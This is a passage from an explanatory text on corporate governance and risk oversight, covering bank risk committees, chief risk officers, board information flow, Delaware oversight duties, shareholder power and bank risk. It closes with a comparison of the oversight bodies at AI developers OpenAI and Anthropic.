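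Compared with a voluntary committee with no experts, one with experts in half its seats was associated with bad loans that were lower by about 0.25% of assets, which is half the 2006 average of 0.5% at banks with committees. But Stulz and colleagues define expertise much more broadly than experience in managing or supervising risk. A member counts as an expert if he or she has outside experience related to a risk committee, has been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or has an MBA or a master's degree in finance, so a marketing executive with an MBA would count.

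The Sharpe ratio measures how well shareholders are paid for risk. It is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility. If a bank's shares return 8% when safe bonds pay 3%, and their volatility is 20%, the ratio is (8 − 3) / 20 = 0.25. Stulz and colleagues use it because they expect a good committee to stop risks that do not pay enough, not necessarily to reduce risk overall. The ratio is a sensible test of whether a committee serves shareholders but a poor test of whether it protects anyone else, because, like measures of tail risk, it can look good until a crash comes.

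Banks whose required committees had more expertise had higher loan losses and higher profits. This resembles Minton and colleagues' finding that financial experts were associated with more risk, and is another reason to doubt that expertise by itself makes a bank safer.

### What the chairs reported

In 2017 Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the risk committee chairs of 14 banks and five chairs at other financial companies. The interviews averaged more than two hours, and the researchers promised anonymity.

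The chairs said their committees spent about half of their meeting time on regulation, such as preparing for inspections or dealing with the results. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, they rated how often the committee disagreed with management over risk policy at an average of 1.7. They said they dealt mainly with the CRO, often between meetings. No chair wanted to give the work back to the audit committee, even at banks that had set up a risk committee because of Dodd-Frank. One compared the audit committee's work to checking the rear-view mirror and the risk committee's to watching the road ahead.

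Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees monitor managers rather than just approving their proposals. The conversations with CROs support this, but the low score for disagreement is ambiguous. A chair who talks to the CRO every week may settle disputes before they reach a meeting, but a committee that never objects to anything would get the same score. The chairs were also volunteers describing their own work. Meeting minutes would be better evidence, but they are available to bank supervisors and not to the public.

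### Why a required committee might change nothing

A committee can work well without reducing risk. Directors at one bank may trust its forecasts and allow it to take more risk, while directors at another find that their bank has taken too much and cut back. The average change in risk could then be zero even though every committee did its job. This explanation fits the evidence but is hard to test, and it should not reassure taxpayers much, since Congress wanted the banks to become safer.

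Another possibility is that the banks with most to gain from a committee already had one, in which case forcing the rest to follow would achieve little. In 2006, large, complicated and thinly capitalised banks were more likely to have committees, which supports this explanation. It does not show that these banks were more careful by nature, since low capital does not suggest caution and their risk rose more in the crisis.

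Caution could still explain why tail risk fell at banks that set up risk committees voluntarily. Stulz and colleagues compared each bank with its own past, which removes the effect of permanent differences in culture but not of changes in culture. A new chief executive who worries about risk might set up a committee and sell risky assets in the same year, and the comparison would then attribute the effect of the sale to the committee.

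Banks may also have complied in form only. The average bank used the word "risk" 170 times in its filings in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that the new requirements did not cause the increase. Supervisors can read a committee's minutes, though, so a completely idle committee would be hard to hide. By 2018, more than half of listed banks with under $10 billion of assets had a risk committee, although the law had never required them to have one. Some may have been imitating other banks or responding to pressure from supervisors, but many boards seem to think a committee is worth having.

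Regulatory work could crowd out a committee's other work. If a committee meets four times a year for three hours and spends half of that time on regulation, it has six hours a year for everything else. This might help explain why voluntary committees did better, because some of them had several years to work before the new rules arrived, while the required ones had none. But some of the time spent on regulation is useful. A stress test makes directors look at what the bank would lose in a crisis, which many boards failed to do in 2006.

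Stulz and colleagues used two AI language models to answer set questions about the interview transcripts. By one model's count, 38% of the chairs who discussed whether committees had enough time for new issues said they did. By the other's, 75% did. The chairs of banks that faced stress tests complained most about the burden.

Finally, a required committee may duplicate work the audit committee was already doing. Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson (2021), in *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality*, provide evidence against complete duplication. They studied the same rule from 2007 to 2016 but looked at banks' financial reporting instead of their risk.

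A bank sets money aside for loans it expects to go bad, and managers can adjust the amount to make profits look steadier. The researchers estimated how much each bank should have set aside, given the state of its loans, and treated the gap between their estimate and the actual amount as a sign of unreliable accounts. The gap shrank at banks that had to separate the two committees, relative to banks that had already done so. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the separation had happened in 2008, they found no effect, which suggests that the improvement did not begin before the law.

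Audit committees may have improved because they had less to do. Accounts were also less reliable where audit committee members sat on other committees or other banks' boards. A bank that fills its new risk committee with the same people as its audit committee may therefore lose much of the benefit.

Better accounts should help supervisors and investors notice trouble, so the rule may have had benefits that risk measures do not capture. It has not measurably reduced banks' losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found lower tail risk at banks with stronger overall risk controls, so other parts of risk management may matter more than having a committee.

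### Limits that the board approves

A risk committee's most concrete power is over the bank's risk-appetite statement, in which the board sets out how much risk it will accept. Managers turn the statement into limits for each part of the business and report any breaches.

Many limits use value at risk, the loss a bank expects not to exceed at a given level of confidence. Suppose a trading desk has a one-day value at risk of $50 million at 99% confidence. It should lose more than $50 million on only two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. But its value at risk is the same whether it loses $60 million or $5 billion on those days. A board that wants to prevent disasters also needs a limit on what the bank could lose in an extreme case, such as a one-third fall in house prices.

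A risk limit also has to hold when it becomes inconvenient. Lehman Brothers raised its firm-wide risk limit several times as it approached bankruptcy, and its directors tolerated increases in risk that they knew about, according to the examiner's report that Wishnick cites. This happened before Dodd-Frank, but the law did not prevent similar trouble at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 and cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion. Wishnick writes that the bank's risk committee tolerated breaches of important internal controls and approved transactions that increased its exposure to rising interest rates.

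These cases show that limits can fail when directors do not enforce them, but not how often limits work, because traders who obey them rarely make the news. A researcher with access to supervisors' records could count how often boards respond to a breach by cutting the risk and how often they raise the limit instead.

### A committee without a stated purpose

Wishnick thinks the Fed's rules are weak because they prescribe procedures for committees without stating what the procedures are for. Congress acted to protect the financial system, but the Fed's rules require the committee to ensure that the bank's risk management is "commensurate" with its size, complexity and activities. The exception is liquidity risk, the danger that a bank cannot pay what it owes on time. At banks with at least $100 billion of assets, the rules explicitly connect this risk to the bank's safety and soundness.

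The omission matters when shareholders and the public want different things. In the earlier example, a bank with equity of 5 considers a gamble with a 98% chance of gaining 1 and a 2% chance of losing 60. A committee could confirm that the bank had measured the gamble correctly, recorded it and kept it within the approved limits, and still allow it. A committee with a duty to keep the bank sound would have grounds to refuse.

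Wishnick read the board risk committee charters of the 16 largest banking groups supervised by the Fed, each with at least $250 billion of assets, to see how they described the committees' purpose. Ten charters, including those of Bank of America, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, did not mention safety, soundness or financial stability. JPMorgan Chase's required its committee to try to preserve the safety and soundness of the group's insured banks. Morgan Stanley's mentioned safety and soundness only in connection with executives' pay.

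Charters are weak evidence of what directors do. Lawyers draft them, and the Fed's supervisors may privately press for caution regardless of a charter's wording. Wishnick does not compare the later losses of banks with different charters, and a comparison of only 16 banks would provide little evidence.

His two main examples of failure, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, also fit other explanations. Credit Suisse, whose US risk committee came under the Fed's rules, lost $5.5 billion lending to a single wealthy investor's firm. Its shareholders had good reason to want that lending stopped. The directors may have misjudged the danger or failed to examine it, and a clearer duty to the public would not have fixed either problem.

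Wishnick suggests that the Fed could require charters to state a purpose, tie committee members' pay to the bank's soundness, and act against individual directors who knowingly or recklessly ignore breaches of risk limits. He accepts that qualified people might then refuse to serve, and that those who did serve might receive less candid information. The charter change would have the smallest drawbacks of these reforms, but would probably be the least effective unless the Fed also enforced it.

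### Safety committees in industry

Board safety committees are the nearest equivalent at industrial companies. BP's case also leaves it unclear what a committee adds, because its board already had one before the Texas City explosion, though without a specialist in process safety.

The Fed's rule that one committee member must have relevant experience is close to what the CSB later recommended for BP. The bank studies give some support to this requirement, but only where banks set up their committees voluntarily. A safety committee depends more than a bank's risk committee on what managers choose to measure. A bank's directors can check its share price and the cost of insuring its debt, which may reveal trouble that managers have not mentioned, but no daily market price reflects the condition of a refinery's pipes.

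## What information reaches the board

A committee that meets every month can still miss a danger that nobody reports to it. BP's managers combined refining figures before giving them to the directors, who therefore could not see how individual refineries were doing. Outside directors depend on managers for most of what they know about a company, and managers may share less with a tougher board.

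### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Their board has two jobs, advising the chief executive and monitoring, which in the model means taking a decision out of the chief executive's hands. Chief executives like advice and hate being overruled. Directors who know more do both jobs better, and most of what they know comes from the chief executive. The model has five steps:

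1. Shareholders choose how independent the board is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A more independent board finds it less costly to confront the chief executive.
2. The company has to choose a project. The chief executive learns which group of projects is worth considering and decides whether to tell the directors, who may or may not find out for themselves.
3. The directors have time to investigate only one group of projects. If they know the right group, they discover which project in it is best for shareholders.
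4. The directors decide how hard to try to take over the decision. They try harder when they are well informed, because they have more to gain from choosing the project themselves.
5. If they succeed, they choose the project. If they fail, they give advice and the chief executive chooses, with a bias towards his or her own preferences.

A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but is more likely to lose control. He or she shares it only if

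A ≥ I × s × (b − s)

Here A is the value of better advice to the chief executive, I is the board's independence, s is the uncertainty that remains after the board's advice, and b is the value the chief executive puts on staying in control. Telling the board raises the chance that it takes control by I × s. The formula subtracts s from b because even an overruled chief executive prefers well-informed directors.

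In the model, a chief executive tells the board everything if its independence is below a threshold, A / (s × (b − s)), and nothing if it is above. Suppose the chief executive's preferred project is 1/12 away from the shareholders' on the model's scale. Then A is 1/18 and s is 1/36, and an informed board takes control five times as often as an uninformed one. If b, the value the chief executive places on control, is 4, the threshold is about 0.5. If b is 8, it falls to about 0.25.

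Shareholders in the model may therefore do best with a board friendly enough that the chief executive shares information with it. But if directors can often find out what they need on their own, shareholders may prefer a fully independent board, even though the chief executive will not share information with it. The argument for friendly boards also applies mainly to companies with a single board. Adams and Ferreira argue that more independence can hurt shareholders in those companies but not in a two-tier system, where a separate supervisory board does the monitoring and the chief executive can take advice from somebody else.

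The model is about choosing investments, and safety warnings are a different kind of information. An engineer's report that a pipe is too thin already contains the advice the chief executive needs: replace the pipe. Directors can add little except an order to spend the money. In the model's terms, A is close to zero, so the threshold is too, and the chief executive has reason to keep the report from a friendly board as well as a strict one. For preventing disasters, the model is therefore a better argument for giving directors sources that the chief executive does not control than for appointing the chief executive's friends.

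The result also depends on chief executives being able to withhold information without penalty. Adams and Ferreira defend this assumption by arguing that part-time directors may not know what information to ask for, and so can't punish a chief executive for withholding it. A director who has run a refinery or a trading desk is more likely to know what to ask for, so expertise may reduce the drawback of independence in the model.

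Nobody has tested the central claim directly, and Adams and Ferreira concede that it would be difficult to measure how much managers tell their boards. Researchers have instead studied the people and rules that are supposed to bring bad news to directors.

### The standing of the chief risk officer

Apart from the chief executive, a bank board's most obvious source of information is the chief risk officer (CRO). Ellul and Yerramilli built a Risk Management Index to measure the CRO's standing and how seriously the board's risk committee takes its work. The index covers 72 listed American banking groups from 1994 to 2009. These groups held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007.

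| Component of the index | Average across all banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a CRO | 81% of cases |
| The CRO is an executive officer | 40% |
| The CRO is one of the five highest-paid executives | 21% |
| The CRO's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| At least one independent director on the risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 31% |
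| The risk committee met more often than the average committee that year | 44% |

Companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so the researchers had to estimate the fourth component for most banks. They combined the six components using a statistical method that gives the most weight to those that tend to rise and fall together, so they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

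Banks with an index one standard deviation higher had 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. The average bank lost 4.7% on its worst days, so this implies a loss of 4.1% to 4.4% instead. In 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored higher before the crisis had about 10.6% lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns. These improvements are useful but too small to make a reckless bank safe.

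A cautious culture could still explain both the strong controls and the low risk. Comparing each bank with its own past gave the largest estimate, 13.2%, but that comparison cannot account for changes in a bank's culture.

To address that problem, they needed something that would change a bank's controls without affecting its risk in any other way, and they used the behaviour of other banks of similar size. Many banks strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, after the Russian crisis and a 1999 law that allowed banks into new businesses. Banks whose peers did so tended to have stronger controls in later years, and the part of a bank's index that its peers' behaviour predicted was still associated with lower tail risk. But banks of similar size are often in similar businesses, so the peers' behaviour may reflect the kinds of risk that all of them faced.

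Ellul and Yerramilli also used the same type of method as Wintoki and colleagues and again found lower risk at banks with a higher index. The standard check on the method's assumptions gave a perfect score, but it tends to do so when the method uses too many historical variables. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot entirely explain their results.

It is also unclear which part of the index matters. When the chief risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the risk committee were tested separately, the committee seemed to account for most of the index's link to lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis. Over the whole period, only the officer's relative pay was linked to lower tail risk across banks, and neither part was linked to it within the same bank over time. The full six-component index predicted risk better than either part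 did.

In an earlier draft, the researchers described the index as partly a measure of how well information about risk reaches the board. It measures this only indirectly. A well-paid CRO and a committee that meets eight times a year make it more likely that directors hear bad news, but the index does not record what the CRO told them. A powerful CRO could also reduce risk by stopping a trader directly, without the board hearing about it.

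On the index, banks with more independent boards had stronger risk controls, and banks whose chief executives had been in office longer had weaker ones. If independence mainly cut directors off from information, one might expect more independent boards to have weaker controls, or at least no link. But the link with independence disappeared in comparisons of each bank with its own past, perhaps because boards changed too little. Banks with more directors who had financial experience had weaker controls, which suggests that boards treat expertise and a strong risk function as alternatives. A board of former bankers may think it can judge the risks itself, although the crisis losses of banks with more financial experts are a reason to doubt that it can.

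Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that banks became no safer when the Dodd-Frank rules forced them to appoint a CRO. That finding doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, because a regulator can more easily require a bank to have a CRO than to listen to one. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's data had a CRO, but fewer than half of those officers were among the five best-paid executives a year later.

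### Whom the chief risk officer reports to

A chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive must either persuade the chief executive to pass a warning to the board or take it there without that support. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether this reporting line matters, using American banks' 2006 annual reports and their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

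One study looked at 372 banks, about one in eight of which had a chief risk officer (CRO) on the executive team. Those banks did no better in the crisis than the others. The study also examined reporting lines at 85 larger banks, whose shares lost 26% on average. Returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the CRO reported directly to the board, and about 28 points lower where the CRO reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. Return on equity followed a similar pattern. In the same analysis, the share of independent directors had no detectable link with returns.

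The differences are suspiciously large. Only seven of the 85 banks had a CRO who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two failures among the six could produce most of the second result. Another 20 banks had a CRO on the executive team but fell into neither group, perhaps because the officer reported to somebody else or the annual report didn't make the reporting line clear. If banks that took risk seriously were more likely to describe their reporting lines, the comparison would partly reflect that.

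Aebi and colleagues also had no natural experiment and found no suitable instrumental variable. A board that insists on hearing from the CRO directly is probably more careful in other ways, so their result is weak evidence that changing the reporting line would make a given bank safer. Still, the change is easy to make and the reasoning behind it is sound. The double reporting line in the Fed's rules gives the board its own source of information while keeping the CRO close enough to managers to know what they are doing.

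In the same study, having a risk committee went with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 went with returns about five points higher. On these figures, banks with a committee did better than those without only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average was about four. Only about 20 banks had a committee, so the figure of six is not very reliable. Still, a committee that rarely meets may lead directors to believe that someone is watching the risks when no one is.

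### Risk officers who favor risk

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that before the crisis many CROs did not want to reduce risk, although the argument so far has assumed that they did. It examines the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. According to an article from the University of Toronto, where Kim Pernell worked, banks with a CRO used substantially more of the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives and swaps that banks trade directly with one another. These banks did not use more futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

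The researchers suggest two reasons, one professional and one psychological. Risk managers had gained influence in the turbulent 1980s and lost it in the 1990s boom, when few people worried about catastrophe. To regain it, they presented themselves as people who could raise profits for a given amount of risk, and the new derivatives looked like a good way to do so. The psychological reason is that once a bank had a senior officer in charge of risk, other managers may have felt they no longer had to police themselves.

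Banks might instead have appointed a CRO because they were planning to trade more derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk controls, which they interpret as banks protecting themselves against the risks they had chosen. Having a CRO was associated with more of the new derivatives but not the old ones. This is consistent with either explanation, because a bank expanding into complicated products needs a specialist more than one trading ordinary futures does. JP Morgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a CRO, and 2008, but these derivatives were spreading quickly among large banks.

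The two studies can also both be right. A CRO might encourage a bank to trade more derivatives but make sure it hedged them, so that it lost less on its worst days. Or the number of CROs may matter less than their power and outlook. The licensing argument fits the weak results for banks that appointed a CRO because a rule required it, since such a bank may feel safer even though its CRO does little to restrain it.

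If Pernell and her colleagues are right, having the CRO report directly to the board is not enough. A CRO who seeks the best return for a given level of risk, and relies on a model that underestimates the chance of a crash, will sincerely tell directors that all is well. Directors would need a second source, such as the internal auditors or an outside specialist, or enough knowledge to ask what the model leaves out.

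### The legal duty to set up a reporting system

American directors can't always excuse themselves by saying that nobody told them. Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts decide what their directors owe to shareholders. In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about the company's compliance with the law, and then to monitor it. A board that sets up a mediocre system in good faith has generally met this duty, so shareholders who sue under it usually lose.

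The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened the duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder's suit against the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. Customers had died after the company sold ice cream contaminated with listeria bacteria. According to JD Supra's account of the ruling, food safety was critical to the business because ice cream was its only product, and the complaint gave the court reason to infer that the directors had no system for staying informed about food safety.

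The allegations that the court accepted at this stage are unusually clear about where information stopped. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) lists them:

- The board had no committee for food safety.
- Managers had no procedure for taking food-safety concerns to the board.
- The board had no regular schedule for discussing the subject.
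- Managers had seen signs of possible contamination before the outbreak and never passed them on.

Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had complied with food regulations. The court replied that this did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). This distinction matters in hazardous industries, where managers deal with inspectors all the time but directors learn what inspectors find only if somebody reports it to them. Jones Day thought the decision did not change directors' duty of oversight but stressed that this duty covers the risks most central to a company's business.

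The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in September 2021, in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Two 737 Max aircraft had crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that the court let most of the shareholders' case go ahead based on allegations that the directors had not set up any mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and had ignored warning signs between the two.

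The two grounds describe different failures. If the board had no mechanism before October 2018, directors would have had to rely on whatever managers chose to mention, and engineers' warnings would have had no regular way to reach them. After the first crash, the board clearly knew about a problem because it was on the news. The question then was whether directors understood that the crash might point to a fault in the aircraft, and whether they were willing to act on it. Better reporting would have helped mainly with the first failure.

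Independence was no defence in either case. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) describes the ruling as one of several in which the court found that independent directors might be personally liable for failing to oversee a company's central risks. If independent directors fear such lawsuits, they have a reason to demand information that a chief executive would rather not share. This weakens the assumption in Adams and Ferreira's model that directors can do little when a chief executive withholds information.

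Neither ruling established what had happened, because both courts were deciding whether the case could continue, and at that stage courts take the complaint's factual claims as true. The cases also have the same weakness as accident inquiries, since shareholders sue only after something has gone wrong.

The larger doubt is whether meeting the duty would prevent many disasters. The Delaware duty did not apply to BP's board because BP is a British company. But the board had a safety committee and yearly reports before the Texas City explosion, so it would probably have passed the test that Blue Bell's board failed. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee and still collapsed. A legal duty to have a reporting system can get some information to a board that had none, but it does little about reports that are vague, too optimistic or ignored.

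The duty also protects shareholders rather than the people a disaster hurts. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. After an explosion in 2010 killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine, shareholders sued directors and officers over the fines the company had to pay and the income it lost when the mine was destroyed.

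### Making executives liable as well

Directors cannot report a danger that executives keep to themselves, so the law might do more by putting pressure on the executives. A January 2009 ruling, *Gantler v. Stephens*, allows a test of this idea. In it, the Delaware Supreme Court stated explicitly for the first time that executives owe shareholders the same duties as directors. The case was about the attempted sale of a small financial company. Its treasurer, who was not a director, had allegedly failed to give a bidder the documents it needed, and the bidder withdrew.

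Shen, Yerramilli and Zou (2021) used the ruling as a natural experiment in *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety*. They expected executives who could be sued to enforce safety rules more strictly and to tell the board about weaknesses sooner and more fully. They point out that part-time directors do not learn of injuries and deaths if managers choose not to report them.

The study used data from 2006 to 2011 to compare workplaces whose parent companies were incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces in the same industry whose parents were incorporated elsewhere. After the ruling, the injury rate at the Delaware companies' workplaces fell by 0.64 per 100 full-time workers relative to the others, or 7.8% of the average rate of 8.1. At a site with 500 workers, that is about three fewer injuries a year out of 41. The rate of severe injuries, those that led to time off or a change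 of duties, fell by 10.5%. This larger fall suggests that the decline was not just underreporting, because managers can leave a small cut out of the records more easily than a worker's absence.

The differences between companies also fit the theory. The fall was greater at companies where no executive responsible for risk, such as the finance chief, the head of compliance or the CRO, sat on the board. At those companies, the ruling exposed the most people to a new legal risk, and directors depended most on reports from people outside the boardroom. The fall was also greater where these executives were well paid relative to the chief executive, as one would expect from Ellul and Yerramilli's work on banks, and at companies that already had a company-wide system for managing risk. It was smaller at companies short of money, where an executive who feared a lawsuit could insist on a repair but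 the company might struggle to pay for it.

The two groups of workplaces had similar trends before 2009, and a gap opened a year after the ruling. The main weakness is that every affected company is incorporated in Delaware, so anything else that changed for Delaware companies around 2009 would look like an effect of the ruling. The usual statistical formulas also tend to exaggerate an estimate's precision when only one state is affected. The financial crisis is the obvious alternative explanation, since companies with fewer orders often have fewer accidents. Shen and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how profits, share returns or employment changed around 2008, which makes this explanation less likely. They also found the same result in a separate set of safety ratings after leaving out 2008 to 2010.

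The study does not show what executives told their boards. Executives could have reduced injuries by enforcing the rules more strictly, without reporting more to the directors. Like the research on the 2003 listing rules, the study also measures everyday injuries, and an executive who wants to avoid a lawsuit may pay most attention to the figures that lawyers can easily find.

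## Directors who do not answer to shareholders

Directors who receive every warning may still accept a dangerous plan if it is profitable for shareholders. The case for independent directors depends on shareholders wanting roughly as much risk as is safe for everyone else. Research on banks suggests that they want more, and some lawyers have proposed that directors should also answer for harm to creditors or the public. Two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, already have directors whom ordinary shareholders cannot choose.

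### Shareholder power and bank risk

Laeven and Levine (2009), in *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking*, compared more than 250 banks in 48 countries. They found that banks took more risk where shareholders had more power relative to managers, as one would expect if managers are usually more cautious than shareholders.

Rules on capital, deposit insurance and banks' activities were also associated with more risk at some banks and less at others, depending on how concentrated the ownership was. One possible explanation is that when a rule makes a bank hold more capital, its return on equity falls, and a powerful owner can press managers to make up the difference with riskier loans. Thousands of small shareholders would struggle to do so. If so, supervisors need to know who controls a bank before they can predict how a safety rule will affect it.

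The link may not be causal, since investors who like risk may have bought large stakes in banks that were already risky. But *Boards of Banks*, by Ferreira and colleagues, cites supporting research by Ing-Haw Cheng, Harrison Hong and José Scheinkman, who found that financial companies with a culture of short-term pay took more risk and argued that their shareholders wanted them to.

### Managers whom shareholders cannot easily replace

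If shareholders push banks towards risk, banks that can resist them should be safer. Ferreira and colleagues tested this in *Management insulation and bank failures*. They read the charters and bylaws of 276 US bank holding companies and worked out how long a majority of shareholders would need to take control of each board. Scores ran from 1 (almost immediately) to 6 (about two years, because shareholders must win votes at two annual meetings in a row). They classed the banks that scored 5 or 6, a little over a third of the sample, as insulated.

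Whether a bank had a staggered board would have been a misleading measure of how protected its directors were from shareholders. About three-quarters of the banks had staggered boards, on which only a third of directors stand for election each year. But at many of these banks shareholders could get around this, for instance by adding seats to the board and filling them. Having a staggered board did not predict whether a bank needed a rescue.

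In 2008 and 2009, 56% of the banks took money from the government's main rescue programme. Banks with real insulation from shareholders in 2003 were 19 percentage points less likely to take it (roughly 44%, against 63% of the others). The gap was between 18 and 22 points after controlling for size and debt, and then for the bank's home state and its directors' independence and banking experience. Banks that became more insulated between 2003 and 2006 were also less likely to take the money, although insulation changed at very few banks.

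As in the other studies of TARP, taking the money is an ambiguous sign of weakness. Part of the gap arose because insulated banks were more likely to refuse it, by about 28 percentage points among banks the government had approved. Ferreira and colleagues think these banks refused because they were stronger. Insulated managers may also have felt freer to reject money that came with limits on their pay.

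When Ferreira and colleagues also counted banks too weak to qualify for the programme as failures, the gap widened to about 35 points, so insulated banks were not simply hiding their weakness by staying out. But insulation did not predict profits or share returns in the crisis, which is odd if insulated banks really were stronger. They suggest that these measures may be too noisy, partly because the rescue itself raised the profits and share prices of weak banks. They claim only that insulation predicts rescues, not that it prevents them.

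Insulation from shareholders also lets managers pursue their own interests. Bank managers would lose their jobs if the bank failed, so they have reason to be cautious, which helps creditors. But worker injuries seldom endanger a chief executive's career. This may explain why Zaman and colleagues found higher penalties, especially for workplace and environmental violations, at companies whose directors owed their seats to the chief executive. Weakening shareholders therefore seems more likely to help prevent a bank's collapse than to prevent harm that a company would survive.

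### Shareholders who own everything else

*Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) argues that risky banks are bad even for most of their own shareholders. Large investors usually own shares in hundreds of companies, and a big bank's failure damages many of the others.

Suppose a fund owns 1% of a bank and 1% of every other listed company. The bank can take a gamble that is worth €100 million on average to its shareholders but has a 2% chance of causing a failure that would wipe €20 billion off the value of the other companies. The fund gains €1 million on average from its shares in the bank and loses €4 million on average from the rest. The bank's share price still rises because it reflects only what happens to the bank. A board that follows the share price will therefore approve the gamble.

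Armour and Gordon doubt that lawsuits or regulators can correct this on their own. Courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses that spread through an economy, and a bankrupt bank could not pay them anyway. Governments often rescue large banks before they fail. Regulation can work better than lawsuits, but a board focused on the share price may find it cheaper to lobby for weaker rules than to obey strict ones. They also criticise reforms in the Dodd-Frank Act that gave shareholders more influence, such as an advisory vote on executives' pay, because the crisis did not come from managers giving the share price too little attention.

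Armour and Gordon propose personal liability as a remedy. Under the business judgment rule, American courts seldom second-guess decisions that directors make in good faith. The proposal would relax this protection at banks whose failure could damage the economy. If misconduct by directors or executives contributed to a large loss, shareholders could sue them on the bank's behalf. Shareholders could sue even if the bank had not failed, so a government rescue would not remove the threat of a lawsuit.

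Under this proposal, directors still answer to shareholders, which avoids creating a vague duty to everyone. But damages based on the bank's own loss could be far smaller than the harm to the economy, so a reply on LexBlog suggests making expected liability higher at firms that can impose larger losses on others. The argument is also weaker outside finance. An explosion that flattens a neighbourhood barely affects a diversified fund, so its managers have little more reason to prevent one than the company's other shareholders do. Armour and Gordon are much more confident about the problem than about their solution.

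### Duties to creditors and the public

Schwarcz (2015), in *Misalignment*, goes further and proposes that managers owe a duty to the public. He points out that most reforms align managers' interests with investors', although much of the harm from a large financial company's failure falls on other people. The published version, *Corporate Risk Taking and Public Duty*, includes a model statute with sections on liability, defences, insurance and whistleblowers. Insurance matters because companies commonly buy policies that cover their directors' legal costs, which gives directors less to fear from a lawsuit.

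Becht and colleagues prefer a board that serves several groups and gives particular weight to creditors who cannot easily protect themselves, such as small depositors. Such a board would refuse the gamble described earlier, in which creditors lose more on average than shareholders gain. Creditors are a narrower group than the public, and their interest in being repaid by the bank is easier to state.

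A director with a broad duty to weigh the interests of shareholders, workers, customers and neighbours can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever group gained from it. The problem is smaller if the duty covers one danger, such as a duty not to approve any plan that could make the bank insolvent if house prices fall by a third, because directors can then be shown to have failed. *Bank Governance and Systemic Approach* argues that American corporate law is also an obstacle, because it treats a company as a contract for maximising shareholder value and so leaves little room for directors who act as agents of the public.

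Somebody also has to be able to dismiss a public-interest director who stops paying attention. Shareholders can vote directors out at the annual meeting, but the public has no such vote, and a board that chooses its own successors may answer to nobody. Governments could appoint and remove public-interest directors, but they might fill the seats with political allies. Most bank supervisors can already remove a bank's directors, and a deposit insurer would have a reason to appoint careful ones because it pays insured depositors when a bank fails.

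The third objection is that directors chosen to represent the public may not understand the business. Many boards or chairs at Germany's state-owned banks and Spain's savings banks had little banking experience. But these cases are weak evidence against a public duty, because a government could appoint retired bank examiners instead.

### The boards of AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that the AI systems they build could cause a catastrophe. Each has a body above or on its board that is outside the normal control of shareholders. At OpenAI this is the board of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which has its own safety committee. At Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for developers to have a board committee or similar body oversee risk. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed in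 late 2026 to let outside assessors work inside the companies.

No outcome data exist for any of these arrangements, and there are too few companies to compare.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust | Oversight body under the EU code | Outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members | Existing members | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | The company | The company |
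| Who can remove them | Other members | Other trustees, when a one-year term ends | The company | The company, by ending the agreement |
| What they learn | The safety committee's chair sees what the company's directors see | Trustees get advance notice of certain key decisions | Whether the company's risk controls are adequate | Depends on the access each company grants |
| What they can stop | The release of a model | Nothing directly, but they can replace most directors | The code does not specify | Nothing, but they can publish |

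OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and in 2019 set up a company under the charity's control to raise money. The directors had a duty to the charity's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and investors could not vote them out. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the board. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who dismissed him lost their seats.

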